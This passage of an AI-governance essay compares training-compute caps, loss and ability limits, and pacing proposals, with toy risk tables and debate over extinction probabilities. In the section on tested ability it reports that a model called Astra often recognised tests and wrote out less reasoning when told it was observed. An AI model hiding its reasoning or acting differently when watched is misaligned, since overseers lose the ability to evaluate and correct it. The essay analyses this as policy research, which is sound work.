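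The lower limit is convenient for MIRI because it makes MIRI's cap safe by assumption. Byrnes's guess for a brain-like algorithm is about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Astra's failure to become an ASI is not evidence about a method that nobody has tried. A 10 per cent chance of such an algorithm appearing within five years would add up to 10 percentage points to every risk in the last three columns, and no cap that inspectors could enforce would remove that added risk.

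The model also assumes that developers catch up and break new ground at the same speed. Developers working under a 10^24 cap can imitate Astra, and Scher estimates that kind of progress at 20-fold a year, which would use up the margin in 2.3 years. Beyond Astra they would have nothing to copy. If progress then slowed to threefold a year, the risk under the cap would be about 18 per cent after five years.

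It is an error in the other direction to assume that recipes improve at the same rate whatever the cap, because researchers need computation to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Capping training and limiting clusters would therefore probably lead to slower gains than the table assumes. The paper acknowledges that the model's assumption is contestable and rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case people worry about most.

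The model also leaves out the automated researcher, which may take far less computation than an ASI and could move the world from the 3-fold column to the 10-fold one. It ignores the time an AI system spends reasoning, which a training cap does not limit. "Risk" in the table means only that a run at the cap would be enough. Somebody would still have to attempt the run, and the result would have to be harmful.

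### Choosing without probabilities

One objection to a low cap is that it may protect nobody, because an ASI may need 10^34 FLOP, or no known method may ever produce one. The usual reply is that setting the cap too high is the worse mistake, because governments can raise a cap that proves too low, but nobody can be sure of containing an ASI.

Researchers who study such choices call uncertainty deep when experts disagree about both the right model and the probabilities to put into it. Some decision rules for these cases don't use probabilities. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed one, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse your choice turns out than the best option would have.

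As an illustration, let doing without stronger AI for some years cost 1 unit, and let an ASI that nobody can control cost 100. Governments choose between a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a cap of 10^28:

| | Regret if an ASI takes less than 10^28 FLOP | Regret if it takes more |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^24 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap of 10^28 | 99 | 0 |

The worst regret is 1 for the low cap and 99 for the high cap, so Savage's rule selects the low cap. It does so no matter how unlikely the first column is, as long as losing control is more than twice as bad as waiting.

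That last feature is also the rule's weakness, because a low cap can lead to disasters too. MIRI's draft allows military strikes on a forbidden data centre as a last resort, and the data centre might belong to a country with nuclear weapons. If the worst outcome of enforcing the low cap is a war that also does 100 units of harm, the low cap's worst regret becomes 101 and the rule narrowly favours the high cap. The result depends on which disasters a person thinks to include. To compare them, governments need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is, so the rule doesn't entirely avoid probabilities.

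### The benefits a low cap gives up

MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Raising the cap later would not help people who had died in the meantime.

The reply is that a training cap leaves existing models in use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues similarly that current abilities are enough for years of innovation and growth once there are data centres to run them.

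This means people would lose less under a cap, but they would still lose something. If the ban had begun when MIRI published its draft in November 2025, people would have kept the models of that time, but would probably not have had most of the mathematical results of 2026. It is unclear whether progress against the diseases that matter most requires a stronger model or more use of existing ones.

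A rough calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI would save a tenth of them, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. In the toy model, raising the cap from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP adds 14 percentage points to the chance that somebody can train an ASI. The calculation counts only the 8 billion people now alive and assumes that an ASI trained too early either kills everyone or does no harm.

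| Chance that such an ASI kills everyone | Expected deaths from raising the cap tenfold | Years of delay that cost as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 114 million | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 million | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 million | 0.2 |

If the chance that an early ASI would be fatal is one in ten, a cautious cap is worth two decades of waiting, but if it is one in a thousand, the cap is worth only about ten weeks. That unknown chance matters more here than the unknown FLOP requirement, and none of the argument's five steps includes an estimate of it.

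### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that nobody can supply that estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but AI has no comparable theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention estimates based on the brain's computation as an example of how weak the assumptions are. That leaves the third way, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

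Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so a habit of exaggerating rare dangers is practically undetectable.

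Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, so the burden of proof is on those who want the restriction. They want governments to adopt measures that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and they reject limits on AI development. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, predicts that the necessary measures will again be less sweeping than alarmed people suppose.

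Aryeh Englander, a reader who replied to the essay on AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if the probabilities are that unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. He accepted the idea of policies that help even if the risk is low, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Neither extreme meets both conditions, since a cap of 10^24 FLOP doesn't help if the risk is low and unrestricted development doesn't help if it is high.

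Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is much stronger against a particular figure, such as any in the last table, than against caution in general. The argument for a low cap can work without an exact probability of extinction, but it needs some reason to think the probability isn't tiny. Without one, the same argument would justify banning any technology whose worst case someone can imagine.

### Watching small runs

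MIRI acknowledges that low caps are harder to enforce. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on a thousand. Sixteen H100 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, while reaching 10^26 in the same time takes 1,600, so inspectors enforcing the higher cap could ignore clusters a hundred times as large.

One argument for a low cap is that it makes cheating less dangerous. A developer who secretly exceeds a 10^24 FLOP cap tenfold reaches 10^25, which GPT-4's developers passed several years ago, while one who exceeds a 10^27 cap tenfold reaches 10^28, more than any known training run has used. Setting the cap well below the largest known run therefore leaves a margin for failed inspections as well as for better training methods. However, this margin helps only against cheats who go slightly over. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in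 about four months whichever cap was in force.

### When the cap comes off

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, calls stopping and then resuming in a worse position "a blunder". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he prefers to choose how fast development goes, but complains that nobody has worked out what that would mean in practice.

A cap could make things worse if chips accumulate while it holds. Suppose it lasts five years and the largest run companies could afford keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. On the day the cap ends, a developer could go straight from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The toy model gives a 39 per cent chance that this run is enough for an ASI, even if nobody has improved the recipe. Without a cap, developers would have scaled up in smaller steps, with some chance of noticing trouble on the way.

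The size of this danger depends on how long the cap lasts and how many chips people build in the meantime. It hardly depends on whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^27, because developers already know what a run of 10^27 produces. The danger is therefore a stronger objection to long halts than to low caps.

Governments could raise the cap tenfold at a time and test the results before each step. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests caps that rise at an adjustable rate. In the toy model, the first step above 10^27 has a 14 per cent chance of producing an ASI. If no earlier step has produced one, the chance is 17 per cent at the second step and 20 per cent at the third. Going slowly therefore doesn't make the steps safer unless people learn more about controlling such systems between steps.

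MIRI would lift its ban only once researchers knew how to build an ASI safely, so a sudden jump would matter less then. A jump is a bigger worry if the agreement collapses, because a country that walks out has no reason to scale up gradually, and its rivals would have to assume that it won't.

### Limits on tested ability and on loss

Governments don't have to write their limits in FLOP. The main alternatives differ in when a developer finds out that it has crossed the line:

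| Limit on | When a developer knows it has crossed | Does it account for better recipes? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | No | The same number buys more ability every year |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Yes, in pretraining | Misses gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Tested ability | After training | Yes | Models may recognise tests |
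| Pace | Before using a new model for research | Partly | Delays dangerous abilities without ruling them out |

A limit on ability is closest to what people care about. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. A developer who wanted to obey such a law could not tell beforehand whether a planned training run would break it.

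Other proposals set the line earlier. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would define thresholds for automated AI research and have companies move resources into other work, such as running models for customers, once they crossed one. This avoids a slowdown before there is evidence of danger, but it depends on someone correctly measuring whether a company has crossed a threshold.

Tests are getting worse at showing whether a model is safe. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

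Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, applies the cliff comparison to rules like these, which require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Even a driver who knew exactly where the edge was should not wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that thieves could steal a company's algorithms whether or not it deployed anything dangerous, and that nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He also expects auditors to approve dangerous models under commercial pressure. These are good reasons not to rely on tests alone, but tests are still needed because a FLOP cap cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one trained with the same amount of computation.

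OpenAI's proposed limit on loss is a compromise. A developer can watch the loss fall during a run and stop in time, but the limit has the gaps that Kaplan pointed out.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a plan that limits how quickly AI can improve itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model and publish serious incidents.
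- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A much more capable new model has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use it to improve later models.
- Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the last principle.

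Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, sees great benefits in the technology and thinks people can build it safely.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei says that delay let the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

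The delays are short by the standard he set himself. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before critical abilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put his plan into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, did a similar calculation for that project:

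| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks to TED-AI; 37 days to ASI |
| 60-day wait | Not given separately | 126 days to ASI |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to "dangerous capabilities" | Not given separately |

A wait gains so little time because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of figures are not independent, since both come from the same family of models, which failed to predict the speed-up of 2026. Lifland's estimate also assumes that every small improvement would have to wait, while Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so the real delay could be shorter.

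The plan's other parts depend on how strictly they are enforced. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the first three principles but doubts that they would bind companies. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy, so a less careful company could also treat a legal report as a formality. He adds that evaluators inside the companies have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

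In the toy model, the chance of having reached an ASI rises by about 15 percentage points a year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by 28 points at the 90-fold growth that METR's figure for Anthropic would imply. A speed limit that halved growth on a logarithmic scale would halve the yearly increase, but developers would still cross all seven orders of magnitude eventually. It would spread the risk over more years, and would reduce the total only if people used those years to learn how to control what they build. A cap could hold the risk down for as long as it lasted, if recipes stopped improving.

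Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger speed limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use no more than 15 per cent of their computation for research on making models more capable, compared with 64 per cent at the paper's illustrative company. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little by itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a blunter measure, a temporary pause in which companies could use all their computation to run models.

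Governments would still have to monitor chips under any of these measures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, including waiting periods, needs verified accounts of how companies use their computation. Without them, a company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the rest. The alternatives would therefore share part of the cost of enforcing a FLOP cap.

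Another advantage of a speed limit over a worldwide cap is that one country can impose it alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computation would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

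Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He names MIRI's draft as one possible model.
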